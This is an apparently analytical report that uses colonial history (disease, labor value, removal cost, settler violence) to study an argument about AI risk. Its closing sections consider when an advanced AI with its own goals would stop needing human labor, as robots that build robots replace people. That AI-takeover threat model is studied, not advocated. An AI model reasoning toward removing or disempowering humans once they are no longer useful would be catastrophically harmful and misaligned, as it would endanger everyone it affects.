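Easterly and Levine (2016), in *The European Origins of Economic Development*, compared all three explanations in one analysis. They compiled the European share of each colony's population, where possible at least a century after contact and at least fifty years before independence. Population density in 1500, whether European diseases killed native people on a large scale, and distance from the equator together account for 54 percent of the variation in that share among 94 countries.

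Their estimates imply the following differences, each with the other two factors held constant:

- Where disease had killed native people on a large scale, the European share was about 14 percentage points higher.
- Going from 0.8 to 9.1 people per square kilometer, the two averages in *Reversal of Fortune*, lowers the share by about 7 points.
- Going from 10 to 40 degrees from the equator raises it by about 23 points.

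Deaths among Europeans had no clear effect once Easterly and Levine controlled for these three factors. The effect became statistically significant again when they added all their other controls, which left only 57 countries in the sample. The result therefore depends on which controls are included, perhaps because the places where many Europeans died were mostly tropical.

Climate, population density and disease together fit the broad pattern well. Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States were temperate and sparsely populated, and disease killed much of the native population. Southern Africa was also temperate and sparsely populated, but it had no general die-off, and Europeans stayed a minority. Latin America had a die-off, but much of the region was tropical or densely populated.

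Easterly and Levine tried to rate each country separately for native deaths, but found so little variation within regions that they marked every country in the Americas and Oceania "yes" and every other country "no". The 14 points for native deaths therefore include the effects of anything else that set those regions apart, such as their long isolation from the Old World's technology. Part of the estimate is also arithmetic, since native deaths raise the European share of the population even if no more Europeans settle.

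Europeans were drawn to temperate land because they could farm it much as they had at home, so distance from the equator partly measures which land settlers wanted. The 54 percent therefore includes some of the effect of settlers' aims, and the other 46 percent also includes bad data and chance, so neither figure separates the effect of aims from other causes.

Easterly and Levine's account also raises the possibility of *reverse causation*, in which disease first killed most of the native people and the empty land then attracted settlers. According to premise 2, by contrast, incomers replaced the native people because they wanted the land. When the Pilgrims reached New England in 1620, they found few native people, because European fishermen had been landing there for decades and had brought diseases. The Pilgrims built Plymouth on the site of Patuxet, a village whose inhabitants had nearly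 all died a few years earlier.

The people of Patuxet died before anyone wanted their fields for an English town. A historian who sorts colonies by aims would correctly record that the founders of Plymouth wanted land and that native people in the area suffered enormous losses, but could miss that the deaths came first. If most settler colonies began this way, the settlers' desire for land would be largely a result of the deaths.

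### Why epidemics killed so many

The losses in the Americas are the strongest evidence that disease mattered more than the colonizers' aims. Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, combined several methods of estimating the population before Columbus and concluded that 56 million people had died by 1600. Their article for general readers, *European colonisation of the Americas killed 10% of world population*, puts the population before contact at more than 60 million, so about nine-tenths of the people died within little more than a century. They calculate that forest grew back over about 56 million hectares, mostly abandoned farmland, and absorbed enough carbon dioxide to help lower the atmospheric level around 1610.

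These totals are uncertain for the same reasons as the estimates for individual countries, and they include people who died of war, hunger and overwork. But the date matters more here than the exact number, because in 1600 neither England nor France had a lasting settlement on the American mainland. The colonizers were Spanish and Portuguese, and they mostly wanted silver, sugar, tribute and workers. Most of the 56 million therefore died in places that no colonizer yet controlled or under rulers who wanted native labor, most clearly in central Mexico and Peru.

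Many historians of Native America object to treating these epidemics as a natural disaster. Jeffrey Ostler's *Surviving Genocide* (2019) and *Beyond Germs* (2015), a collection edited by Catherine Cameron, Paul Kelton and Alan Swedlund, argue that colonizers' actions made disease much deadlier. People who are hungry, exhausted or crowded into camps die of infections they might otherwise survive. War and slave raids also spread disease, broke up families and reduced births.

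Kelton found no good evidence of smallpox in the American Southeast as a whole until 1696, when it spread along the routes of the English trade in native slaves. This casts doubt on the common claim, which Easterly and Levine repeat, that Hernando de Soto's expedition spread smallpox there in the 1540s, long before British settlers came. If Kelton is right, the epidemic followed colonial violence rather than clearing the way for it.

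The Cherokee population was recovering until settlers took the Cherokees' land. About 12,400 Cherokees were counted in the Southeast in 1809 and about 16,500 in 1835, although several thousand had moved west in the meantime. In 1838 the US Army forced most of those who remained into camps, where dysentery, measles and whooping cough spread, and then sent them to what is now Oklahoma. A common estimate is that 4,000 died, though historians' figures vary widely. The immediate cause was usually disease, but the population had been growing despite disease for a generation.

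Blocked recovery can matter more than the epidemics themselves. Suppose a new epidemic kills 30 percent of a people every thirty years. If births exceed deaths by 1 percent a year in between, the share of the original population left after four epidemics and 120 years is

(0.7 × 1.01³⁰)⁴ ≈ 79%

If hunger and displacement reduce that growth to zero, the same four epidemics leave

0.7⁴ ≈ 24%

The germs are equally deadly in both cases. Most of the second people's loss is due to whatever kept them from recovering.

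This reply is persuasive about the colonizers' responsibility, but it does less to support premise 3. Forced labor also weakened people and drove them from their homes, as it did under the Spanish labor drafts in Peru and under King Leopold's rubber quotas in the Congo, where the people were not newly exposed to European diseases. Acemoglu and colleagues mention in a footnote to their 2001 article that Africans whom colonial powers forced to move had very high death rates, probably because immunity to malaria is local. Ostler and *Beyond Germs* show that colonizers' treatment of native people affected the death toll. To support premise 3, they would also need to show that colonizers who wanted land did more of this damage than colonizers who wanted workers.

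### What is left for aims to explain

Sorting the cases by both disease and aims shows how much of the difference disease explains. The table leaves out Fiji and the resource enclaves because the aims there were disputed or of another kind.

| | Settlers wanted land (in Africa, labor too) | Colonizers wanted labor and taxes |
|---|---|---|
| Native people new to Eurasian diseases | Mainland Australia, Tasmania, United States, Canada, New Zealand: lost 54–99%, and lost their majority | Central Mexico, Peru: lost 80–96% or about that, but kept their majority under colonial rule |
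| Native people long exposed to them | South Africa, Southern Rhodesia, Kenya: no known lasting fall overall. Algeria: lost perhaps 30%. All kept their majority | India, Java, Nigeria: no known lasting fall. Congo: lost 9–50%. All kept their majority |

Deaths depend much more on the row than on the column. Every people in the top row lost more than half its population, whether the colonizers wanted land or labor. In the bottom row, only Algeria and the Congo, one in each column, had a large and lasting fall in population. There are exceptions within countries, such as the Khoikhoi of South Africa, but they do not change the overall pattern.

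The loss of a majority follows a different pattern. Native people lost theirs only where they faced both epidemics and land-hungry settlers (top left), and apparently both were necessary. Mexicans and Peruvians kept their majority despite epidemics, and Africans kept theirs despite land-hungry settlers.

That isn't good evidence for premise 3, because Mexico and Peru were far more densely populated than Australia, and even a tenth of their people outnumbered the Spaniards. A better test would be a sparse population, new to smallpox, whose colonizers wanted its labor. Paraguay and the fur-trading regions of northern Canada come fairly close, although few farmers would have wanted the Canadian land anyway.

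The most informative comparisons would be between peoples who were similarly vulnerable to disease but whom colonizers wanted for different things. Neighboring peoples within one region could provide such a comparison, provided that colonizers did not simply choose the larger and more settled group as workers. Wolfe's comparison of enslaved Africans with Native Americans does not, because the two groups differed in immunity.

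Another test is to follow one people through a change in what colonizers wanted, provided the change had a cause unrelated to the native population, such as a gold discovery. In California, for example, Spanish missions and Mexican ranches used native workers for decades before the American gold rush of 1849. Immunity normally builds up over time and makes later epidemics milder, so disease alone would be an unlikely explanation if native losses accelerated after the colonizers stopped needing workers.

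A researcher could also add native population figures to Arias and Girod's 444 territories, though those figures would be hard to get. With enough data, the researcher could compare territories that had similar native societies and epidemics but different resources, to see whether more native people survived where colonists relied on their labor.

On present evidence, colonizers' aims explain little of the initial collapse in the Americas. They probably explain more of what came afterward, including whether the survivors kept their land and could recover. The native population of Mexico roughly tripled under Spanish rule between the mid-seventeenth century and 1810, while that of the United States was still falling in the late nineteenth century. Population density and hierarchy may also explain some of that contrast, but nobody has measured how much.

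Native populations in the settler colonies fell by 54 to 99 percent, but much of that loss depended on diseases that have no counterpart in the AI case. A forecaster should not treat those figures as an estimate of what an AI that wanted land would do to people. The natives' loss of land and majority status is a better candidate for comparison, though it also depended on how few of them were left.

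Population density is harder to apply to AI. More than eight billion people now live in organized states, which makes humanity more like India in 1800 than Australia in 1788. But density protected a population in two ways. It made people difficult to remove, which could still matter to an AI. It also made them worth keeping for their work and taxes, and that protection would disappear if the AI had no use for either.

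## What led colonizers to keep native people alive

Disease killed vast numbers of native people whatever the colonizers wanted, but colonizers still decided what to do about the survivors. A colonizer who cared only about gain would have weighed three things:

- *Labor value* is what native workers bring in beyond the cost of feeding and controlling them, compared with the next-best workers available.
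- *Land value* is what the colonizer gains by taking over what the people occupy or use.
- *Removal cost* is what it costs to kill, expel or confine them, including resistance, law and reputation.

Such a colonizer leaves a people in place when

labor value + removal cost > land value

Suppose a native people works on a colonizer's plantation and produces crops worth £10,000 a year. Feeding and guarding the workers costs £4,000, and nobody else can do the job, so their labor value is £6,000. Sheep on the people's own land would earn the colonizer £8,000 a year, but removing the people would cost the equivalent of £5,000 a year. The labor value and removal cost total £11,000, which is more than the £8,000 from the sheep, so the colonizer lets the people stay.

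Then ships begin to bring in workers who can produce the same crops for £5,000 a year in wages and fares. The plantation would make £5,000 without the native people, only £1,000 less than with them, so their labor value falls to £1,000. Adding the removal cost gives £6,000, less than the £8,000 from sheep on their land, so the colonizer removes them even though they are still the cheaper workers. With these figures, the colonizer would have kept them only if the newcomers had cost more than £7,000 a year.

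Who pays for the removal also matters. If settlers get the land while a government overseas pays the soldiers, removal costs the settlers nothing. They then compare £6,000 with £8,000, and want the native people gone even if no other workers are available.

Arias and Girod likewise modeled colonists as maximizing profit. The native rulers in their study raised labor value, in the rule's terms, because they made workers cheaper to control. Few real colonizers calculated this way, and many acted out of hatred, fear or religion. But if the rule predicts outcomes fairly well, that supports premise 3 of the argument about AI, that colonizers' aims caused much of the difference between the two kinds of colony.

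### Where the killing was worst

The sociologist Michael Mann reached a similar view by comparing colonies. In the 2000 essay, Mann places the worst violence in parts of the Americas and Australia where settlers took nearly all the fertile land and could not use the people living there effectively as slaves. Settlers in these places typically moved from forced deportation to mass killing. In Mexico, by contrast, the conquerors needed native allies. Spanish rule was brutal, but an essay on Mann's work in New Left Review calls it fundamentally less exterminist than the settler democracies of Australia and the United States.

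Stannard's *American Holocaust* (1992) draws the same contrast between the Spanish and the British, who had little use for Indian servants and wanted only Indian land. That contrast is too simple for the early Carolinas, where English traders bought tens of thousands of native captives. But the traders shipped many of them to the Caribbean, where captives could not easily run home. The captives' labor was valuable only elsewhere, so it gave the traders no reason to leave them where they were.

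Mann (2005) also argues in *The Dark Side of Democracy* that colonies became more murderous the more settlers controlled their institutions, and that governments and churches were usually milder than the settlers. Mann adds that a stronger group is likely to turn to murder when it expects little physical or moral risk to itself, which this report calls a low removal cost.

New Left Review offers a counterexample to Mann's ranking by settler power, the mass deportation of Circassians and Chechens from the Caucasus in the 1860s. The Russian emperor's armies carried it out, and no settler parliament had asked for it. The case does fit the point about risk. Mann's ranking also has a weakness as evidence about causes, because settlers tended to win control in the colonies where they most wanted land. That makes it hard to tell how much their control mattered apart from their desire for land.

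In *Settlers, workers, and the logic of accumulation by dispossession* (2020), Englert argues, like other Marxist critics of Wolfe, that settlers both eliminated and exploited native people, and sometimes moved from one to the other. *What is at Stake in the Study of Settler Colonialism?* (2020), a Developing Economics blog post summarizing Englert's argument, names Algeria, South Africa and Mexico as settler regimes that developed mainly by exploiting native people.

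Davies (2023) objects separately, in *The World Turned Outside In*, that Wolfe's followers now treat elimination as a goal in itself. It was originally supposed to follow from the pursuit of land, which had economic causes that historians can study. Both objections damage Wolfe's theory more than they damage the rule. A colonizer seeking gain would exploit a people while their labor was valuable and remove them if its value fell, so one would expect colonizers to move between the two.

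The rule fits less well with Englert's claim that settlers fought each other over the proceeds, because it treats "the colonizer" as one decision-maker. A people's labor can be valuable to an employer and a threat to a settler who wants the same job. In an interview with rs21, a British socialist group, Englert cites strikes by white South African workers in the early twentieth century. In the largest, in 1922, white miners fought their employers' plan to give some of their jobs to Africans at lower pay. Zionists had a similar quarrel over hiring Palestinians, and Davies notes that cheap Arab labor did much to thwart early Zionist settlement.

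Colonial governments could also sell land to pay for replacement workers. Edward Gibbon Wakefield, a British promoter of colonies, thought that wages in settler colonies were too high because workers could easily get their own farms. As Davies explains, Wakefield wanted governments to put an artificial price on land so that settlers would have to work for wages until they could afford to buy some. Land sales also paid for migrants' passages to Australia, so the more Aboriginal land the colonial governments sold, the less employers needed Aboriginal labor.

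### Herders and hunters at the Cape

In the Cape Colony, the same settlers treated two neighboring peoples differently, the Khoikhoi herders and the San hunter-gatherers. Both were vulnerable to smallpox, and Dutch-speaking farmers took the land of both. But the farmers had much more use for the Khoikhoi as servants, because the Khoikhoi already knew how to look after livestock.

Farmers on the frontier formed mounted militias, called commandos, to hunt the San. One large expedition in 1774 reported killing about 500 and capturing about 240. The commandos mostly killed men and took women and children back to the farms as forced laborers. So even the San had some value as laborers, but only as individuals whom farmers could train and guard, and this did not protect the bands they came from.

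The historian Adhikari argues in *'We are Determined to Exterminate Them'* that hunter-gatherers were especially likely to suffer genocide when they met stock farmers who sold to world markets. These farmers needed enormous pastures and few workers. Their animals fouled the water and trampled the plants that the hunter-gatherers ate, while the farmers shot the game. Hungry bands then killed livestock. The farmers lived far apart and were often in debt, so a few raids could ruin them, and many responded by killing any native person they found.

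In terms of the rule, stock raids could make the San's labor value negative, because the San did little work for the farmers and the raids cost the farmers money every year. Resistance made the San harder to remove, which slowed the farmers' advance for some decades, but it also gave the farmers another reason to want them gone.

Adhikari thinks competition for land was the main cause of the killing, though racism made it easier to justify. The best evidence is the Griqua, a mainly Khoikhoi-speaking people who began raising livestock for the market in the 1810s and 1820s. They soon became as deadly to the San as white farmers, and cleared the San from most of the country north of the Cape Colony. Herders who raised animals mainly for their own use had also fought hunter-gatherers, but they needed less land and sometimes took them in as dependents.

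The strength of demand for the farmers' products also seems to have mattered. Tasmania and Victoria sold wool to Britain's growing mills, and colonists effectively destroyed Aboriginal society in each within about fifteen years of the start of large-scale stock farming. At the Cape, where the market was smaller, the same process took much longer. This is the pattern one would expect if land value influenced the killing. But market demand cannot explain all of the difference, because the Australian colonists also had more immigrants and, in Victoria, better guns.

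### Cattle stations in northern Australia

Some colonists explicitly judged Aboriginal people by their usefulness. Adhikari reports that in the early 1880s, colonists in northern Queensland told the Norwegian ethnographer Carl Lumholtz that Aboriginal people were unwilling to work "and hence they are not fit to live." Adhikari counts Western Australia as an exception to the usual pattern because its economy depended on hunter-gatherers' labor.

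The same was true of cattle stations, or ranches, across much of the tropical north. They were remote and hot, and white stockmen were scarce and expensive. Stockmen and police first killed hundreds of Aboriginal people, and then many station owners let the survivors camp near the homestead. The men mustered cattle and the women did domestic work, usually for rations, clothing and little or no cash. In return they could stay on their own country and keep up their ceremonies, especially in the wet season, when there was little work.

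Aboriginal workers' labor helped protect them from expulsion but did less to protect their health. In the 1940s Vesteys, a British meat company with huge cattle stations in the Northern Territory, worried that it was running short of Aboriginal workers. It hired the anthropologists Ronald and Catherine Berndt to find out why. They reported bad food, poor housing, few births and many infant deaths. Vesteys had not spent enough to keep its workers' children alive, even though it needed them as future workers.

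This arrangement ended when labor became more expensive. In 1966 Australia's industrial court ruled that Aboriginal stockmen should receive the same wages as white ones from December 1968. Station owners were also beginning to use helicopters, trucks and better fences, so they needed fewer workers. Many owners dismissed their Aboriginal workers and made whole families leave, and camps grew up on the edges of northern towns.

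The rule predicts this removal, since the value of the families' labor had collapsed. But nobody massacred them, as stockmen might have done eighty years earlier. Killing was no longer a practical way to remove people, while eviction was still easy. Some people even gained land. The Gurindji had walked off Vesteys' Wave Hill station in 1966 to demand better pay and then their own land, and in 1975 the Australian government gave them a lease on part of it.

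### Forced labor and killing in California

Control of California passed from rulers who depended on native workers to settlers who mostly did not. At the start of the gold rush, native people worked in the mines as well as on the ranches. An American officer who toured the goldfields in 1848 estimated that more than half of the about 4,000 people digging there were Indians, many of them working for ranch owners.

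That changed in 1849, when tens of thousands of migrants arrived. Most of them worked for themselves, and they saw a rancher with fifty Indian workers as unfair competition. They drove the Indians out of many goldfields. California's non-native population grew from perhaps 15,000 in 1848 to about 380,000 by 1860, so employers had plenty of other workers.

Mann puts the native population at 310,000 in 1769, half that in 1848 and 31,000 in 1860. On those figures, it fell by about 0.9 percent a year under Spanish and Mexican rule and by about 12.5 percent a year over the next twelve years. Disease alone probably doesn't explain the acceleration. The change in what colonizers wanted is one possible cause, but the number of newcomers had also grown enormously and settlers had taken over the government.

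Mann cites a common estimate that about 60 percent of the deaths in California were from disease, 30 percent from hunger and 10 percent from deliberate killing, and that killing accounted for a larger share after 1850. In *An American Genocide* (2016), the historian Benjamin Madley documents at least 9,400 killings of California Indians by non-Indians between 1846 and 1873, and thinks there may have been 16,000 or more. The state paid many of the killers. According to Mann, the legislature raised $1.1 million for militias in 1850 and 1851. These payments brought the settlers' cost of removal close to zero, as in the example where a government pays the soldiers.

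Yet many Californians wanted Indian workers. An 1850 state law let white people obtain custody of Indian children and pay Indian convicts' fines in return for work. In 1860 the legislature made it easier to bind Indians to service. Kidnappers raided villages for children to sell, and sometimes killed the parents first. Demand for labor was a motive for these killings, because buyers wanted children who had no parents to run back to.

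Even workers who had not been kidnapped often did not have families. In *Indian Survival on the California Frontier* (1988), the historian Albert Hurtado finds that ranch work helped some Indians survive, but that employers often housed men and women apart from their spouses and kin. Individual workers could therefore survive while their people died out.

California also had places where hardly anyone wanted native labor. Adhikari reports that the Yuki, in the north of the state, numbered perhaps 12,000 when settlers invaded their land in the mid-1850s and no more than 300 a decade later. H. L. Hall, who managed livestock for a wealthy judge, was one of the worst killers. He boasted of provoking the Yuki into conflict and recruited men prepared to kill every Yuki they met.

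### Mining gold on Hispaniola

On Hispaniola, the island that Haiti and the Dominican Republic now share, the demand for labor was itself deadly. Columbus saw the Taíno, the native people of the region, as potential workers from the beginning. Soon after landing in the Bahamas in 1492, he wrote that "with fifty men they could all be subjected" (quoted in The New York Review of Books). On Hispaniola, Spanish governors assigned Taíno villages to individual colonists, who made the men dig for gold for months at a time.

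Serious estimates of the Taíno population in 1492 run from under 100,000 to several million. Spanish counts fell from about 60,000 in 1508 to about 26,000 in 1514. By the 1540s only a few hundred people were living as Taíno, although many people in the Caribbean today have Taíno ancestors.

The first recorded smallpox epidemic on Hispaniola began in late 1518. In *Return to Hispaniola* (2003), the demographer Massimo Livi Bacci argues that forced labor had already caused most of the population loss by then. Miners could not plant crops, the Spanish broke up villages by moving people around, and they counted very few children in 1514. Smallpox cannot explain the losses before 1518, but other diseases may have struck earlier without being recorded, so Livi Bacci's account is not certain.

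Destroying one's own workforce can be profitable. Suppose a mine owner earns £10 a year beyond upkeep from a well-fed worker who lives another twenty years, or £20 a year from a worker driven so hard that he dies after five. Over twenty years, the owner earns £200 from one well-fed worker or £400 from four overworked workers in succession. Working people to death requires three replacements, so it is more profitable if each replacement costs less than about £67.

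On Hispaniola, workers were cheap to replace at first. The governor assigned Taíno workers to colonists for free, and a new governor might reassign them, so colonists had little reason to look after them for the long term. When too few Taíno were left, the Spanish raided the Bahamas and carried off most of the people there. They then bought more and more enslaved Africans, especially for sugar estates.

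*Colonial Policy from the Sixteenth to the Eighteenth Century*, a chapter in Max Weber's *General Economic History*, likewise describes plantation slavery as profitable only with ruthless discipline and a constant supply of new slaves. Owners in the United States had more reason to keep slaves alive after 1808, when they could no longer legally import replacements. King Leopold's agents in the Congo had less reason to keep villagers alive, because they did not own them and earned bonuses based on the current year's rubber collection.

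### The Herero and Nama

In German South-West Africa, now Namibia, German farmers and merchants depended on African herders and laborers. When the Herero rebelled in January 1904, Governor Theodor Leutwein wanted to defeat them and then negotiate. He told officials in Berlin that destroying the Herero would be an economic mistake, because the colony needed them as cattle breeders and workers.

Kaiser Wilhelm II gave command of the war to General Lothar von Trotha, who did not answer to the governor. After a battle in August, German troops drove the Herero into the Omaheke desert and cut them off from the waterholes. In October Trotha ordered soldiers to shoot any Herero man found within the colony's borders and to drive away the women and children. Mann estimates that only 15,000 of 80,000 Herero were still alive by 1915. The Nama, who lived farther south and rebelled later in 1904, lost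 about half of their roughly 20,000 people.

Berlin withdrew Trotha's order in December 1904, partly because of pressure from missionaries. The army then put the survivors in camps and made them work, including on railways. By the army's own figures, about 7,700 of roughly 17,000 prisoners, or 45 percent, had died by March 1907. Employers did want native workers, and complained of a shortage within a few years.

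The rule fails here unless one considers whose gain affected the decision. Farmers lost workers when the Herero died, but Trotha did not depend on Herero labor. In *Absolute Destruction* (2005), the historian Isabel Hull argues that the German army had come to expect total victory in any war and had few ways to stop short of it. On that account, the killing did not begin as a plan to take land. Mann puts more blame on settlers, some of whom openly called for a "clean sweep" of the natives. After the war the government took nearly all Herero and Nama land, which would have suited those settlers.

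Labor demand again failed to protect native people after the war. Adhikari notes that the colony's economy was booming and desperately short of workers, yet the government pursued genocidal policies toward some of its hunter-gatherers. Officials and farmers had come to see them as cattle thieves and vagrants who would never make useful workers. Even a colonizer who spares people for their labor has to estimate what that labor is worth, and one who holds them in contempt will tend to underestimate it.

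### Resistance, law and reputation

Some peoples kept their land because it would have been too hard to take. Between 1866 and 1868 the Lakota and their allies attacked a chain of US Army forts so effectively that the government abandoned them and, in the Treaty of Fort Laramie (1868), promised the Lakota a large reservation that included the Black Hills. But in 1874 an army expedition found gold there, which made the land worth another war. The government tried to buy the hills, fought the Lakota when they would not sell, and took the hills in 1877, less than a decade after the treaty.

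In New Zealand the cost of war mattered differently, because Britain paid most of it. In 1863–64 more than 10,000 British soldiers helped the colony invade the Waikato, a fertile Māori district south of Auckland. The colonial government then confiscated much of the district. The British government soon tired of paying for land that settlers would enjoy, and withdrew its troops over the following years. The settlers did not want to invade the Māori king's remaining territory at their own expense. It stayed largely closed to Europeans until the early 1880s, when Māori leaders negotiated its opening.

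This supports part of Mann's argument. Overseas governments often restrained settlers because the governments had to pay for frontier wars and got little of the land. Mann notes that most Indians sided with Britain in the American War of Independence, despite its dubious record. But an overseas government could also pay for a war of conquest, as Britain did in the Waikato, or start a campaign of destruction under its own general, as Germany did.

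A government that wanted to protect native people could not always do it. In 1542 the Spanish crown tried to phase out the grants of native labor to conquerors. Settlers in Peru rebelled and killed the king's viceroy, and the crown gave up the main part of the reform. According to Adhikari, the governor of Tasmania and the minister in London tried to moderate violence against Aboriginal people in the 1820s and 1830s. The minister feared an "indelible stain" on Britain's record if the Aboriginal people died out, but settlers had already occupied the grazing land.

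Humanitarian campaigns could discourage killing by making killers fear punishment or disgrace. In 1838 stockmen at Myall Creek, in New South Wales, murdered at least 28 Aboriginal people. The colony's governor answered to officials in London who were sympathetic to reformers, and the colony hanged seven of the men. The hangings outraged many settlers, and afterward some of them took more care to hide their killings. A law that few people will enforce on a distant frontier may change how people kill without much reducing the number of deaths.

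Campaigners in the United States nearly stopped the Indian Removal Act of 1830. Missionaries and women's groups sent petitions against it, and the House of Representatives passed it by only 102 votes to 97. Mann is right that no movement for Native Americans ever matched the campaign against slavery, but the close vote shows that Congress did not treat removal as inevitable. A few more votes against the Act might have made it much harder to expel the Cherokees, whose labor white Georgians hardly needed.

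### Land not worth taking

A people whose labor had little value to colonizers could still be safe if their land had little value too. Adhikari gives the example of Bechuanaland, now Botswana, where there was hardly any market for livestock and the colonial government was more protective than most. Colonizers there treated hunter-gatherers paternalistically instead of killing them in large numbers. Hunter-gatherers across the border in German South-West Africa suffered much worse.

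In the northern forests of Canada, fur traders wanted beaver pelts and had little interest in farming. They needed native people to trap animals, guide canoes and supply food. Nancy Shoemaker notes in an American Historical Association essay that marriages by local custom were more common under this extractive colonialism than in settler or planter colonies. These marriages gave traders relatives who could help them. Trade also brought disease and alcohol, but for a long time the companies had no reason to clear native people from the land.

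The political scientist Lachlan McNamee explains in *Settling for Less* (2023) why governments stop settling frontiers even when they want to continue. A government may want loyal settlers to hold a border or a largely minority province, but it needs people willing to go. Free land is attractive in a poor country. As the country grows richer and city wages rise, the government has to offer more and more to get people to move to a remote farm.

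Australia, one of McNamee's cases, hoped to attract white farmers to New Guinea and to its own tropical north in the early twentieth century, but few wanted to leave the southern cities. New Guineans remained the overwhelming majority, and Papua New Guinea became independent in 1975. McNamee also argues that rising wages elsewhere in China made it harder to attract Han Chinese settlers to Xinjiang, and that the government turned to harsher control of the Uyghurs already there.

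McNamee's account is persuasive about settlers but covers only one reason for taking land. A richer colonizer may lose interest in farmland and still want land for uses that need few residents. Britain was already a rich, urban country when it emptied Banaba for phosphate mining and the Chagos Islands for an air base. Xinjiang shows another limit of the account, since a government that cannot replace a people with settlers may still confine them.

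### When being needed protected people

The table compares who needed each people's labor with who controlled the violence against them.

| People | Who wanted their labor | Other workers available | Who controlled the violence | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khoikhoi | Cape farmers | Slaves, who were expensive | Mostly farmers | Lost their land, but many survived as servants |
| San | Farmers, who wanted mainly women and children | Khoikhoi | Farmers' militias | Militias destroyed most bands in the colony |
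| Aboriginal people on northern cattle stations | Station owners | Few until the 1960s | Station owners and police | Stayed after early killings, then faced eviction |
| California Indians | Ranchers and buyers of children | Hundreds of thousands of migrants | Settler militias and the US Army | Fell by about 80 percent in twelve years |
| Taíno of Hispaniola | Mine owners | Captives from other islands, then Africans | The mine owners and their governor | Their society collapsed within about fifty years |
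| Herero | Farmers and the governor | Few at the time | A general who answered to Berlin | About 80 percent died |

Colonizers' need for native labor protected native people most where replacement workers were expensive and employers controlled the violence. The cattle stations met both conditions for about seventy years. In South-West Africa, replacements were hard to find, but employers had no control over Trotha. Employers on Hispaniola did control the violence, but replacing workers was so cheap that they had little reason to keep them alive.

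Native people's survival also depended on whether colonizers needed whole communities or only individual workers. In India and Java, most of the revenue came from peasants who fed themselves, raised children and farmed in their own villages. A ruler who destroyed the villages would have lost that revenue. Mine owners needed only adults who could dig, and a household in California might want only a child. Colonizers could meet those needs even while the native population died out. But village farming did not guarantee safety, as the famines in India showed.

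These cases support a weaker version of premise 3. What colonizers wanted affected who lived, most clearly at the Cape, where the same farmers kept Khoikhoi servants and hunted the San. But a need for labor protected people less reliably than the contrast between Australia and India suggests. Six peoples are also too few to show how often it did so, especially since historians study these six largely because the violence against them was extreme.

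Native people also had protections that did not depend on being needed. Planters in Fiji preferred Indian workers, but Fijians kept most of their land because a governor stopped its sale. The hunter-gatherers of Bechuanaland were protected because few outsiders wanted their land. By the time station owners in northern Australia no longer needed the Gurindji, the Gurindji had supporters in the cities, including trade unions and eventually a prime minister, Gough Whitlam, who formally returned land to them in 1975.

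## Whether an advanced AI would need human labor

Premise 4 of the argument about AI includes the claim that a powerful AI would not need human labor. No AI system in use today fits that description, though a later one might. An AI with goals of its own could therefore depend on people at first, as the British in India depended on Indians for their income, and later lose that dependence, which would put it in a position more like that of a sheep farmer in New South Wales.

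### What today's systems need from people

AI programs run on hardware that people make, power and repair. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, mostly because of confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software restarted the run nearly every time, but people had to replace the broken parts.

Replacing an AI's chips takes far more people. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine has more than 100,000 parts. The suppliers of those parts depend on miners, refiners and truck drivers, who need farmers, doctors and teachers. If an AI got rid of all these people today, its electricity would probably fail within weeks, and it would have no way to get new chips.

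Under the rule about what led colonizers to keep native people alive, the value of native labor depends on how well other workers could replace it. Today's AI has no substitute for human workers in most physical jobs, so human labor is worth more to it than any land it could gain by removing people. A few thousand captive technicians could not keep the supply chain running, so AI also needs whole societies, much as the rulers of India and Java needed whole villages.

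### AI minds and human hands

AI has improved faster at mental work than at physical work, so for a period it may make plans that people carry out. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe such a period in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. For example, an AI could watch through a camera on an electrician's headset and talk her through a repair she had never learned. They argue that such direction could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years.

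An AI in that position would resemble the government of a colony of rule, since it would direct a large population whose work it could not do itself. But it would have less reason than the British to care about the next generation. If it expected capable robots within ten years, it would benefit from keeping adult workers healthy but would not need the work of a child born today. Vesteys, the meat company in northern Australia, neglected its Aboriginal workers' children even though it expected to need their labor later.

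How long an advanced AI would need human labor depends mainly on robots. About five million robots work in factories, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026), but most are fixed arms that repeat a set of movements. Humanoid robots, which are shaped roughly like people so that they can work in places built for people, are much less common and less proven. People were still faster in August 2026, according to the title of Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). Experts warned in The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026) that humanoids might not deliver the promised efficiency gains.

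Industry executives said in *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026) that the robots struggle with tasks that need intuition or depart from a programmed routine. Repair work often involves such tasks because things break in unexpected ways, so people may keep repair jobs longer than assembly jobs.

Robots are already cheap enough to replace many workers if they become capable enough. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reports that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500 and that Tesla is aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. In the article's example, a $30,000 robot does the work of someone paid $30 an hour. It would cover its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of nonstop work. At half a person's speed it would need twelve weeks, and electricity and repairs would add to that. Most employers would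 be interested even if the robot took a year to pay for itself.

Production is growing too. On September 12, 2026, the Chinese company UBTech opened a humanoid factory in the southern city of Liuzhou, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026). TechRadar's *UBTech reveals world-first robot factory that can build an android* reports that the plant can make a robot every ten minutes and 10,000 a year. At that speed, 10,000 robots take fewer than 1,700 hours, or about one eight-hour shift a day for most of the year. Running day and night, the same lines could in principle make about 50,000 a year, which is still tiny compared with the world's more than three billion workers.

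### Robots that build robots

People's physical work would lose its value to an AI once robots could mine ore, make parts, assemble more robots and repair whatever broke. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that with today's manufacturing technology, such an economy could double its stock of robots about once a year. They think much smaller machines might eventually double in days or weeks. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling and the limits natural resources might set.

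A stock of 10,000 robots, one year's output at Liuzhou, would pass a billion after 17 doublings. That would take 17 years if the stock doubled every year and about four months if it doubled every week. The starting number matters much less than the doubling time, since starting with 80,000 robots would save only three doublings.

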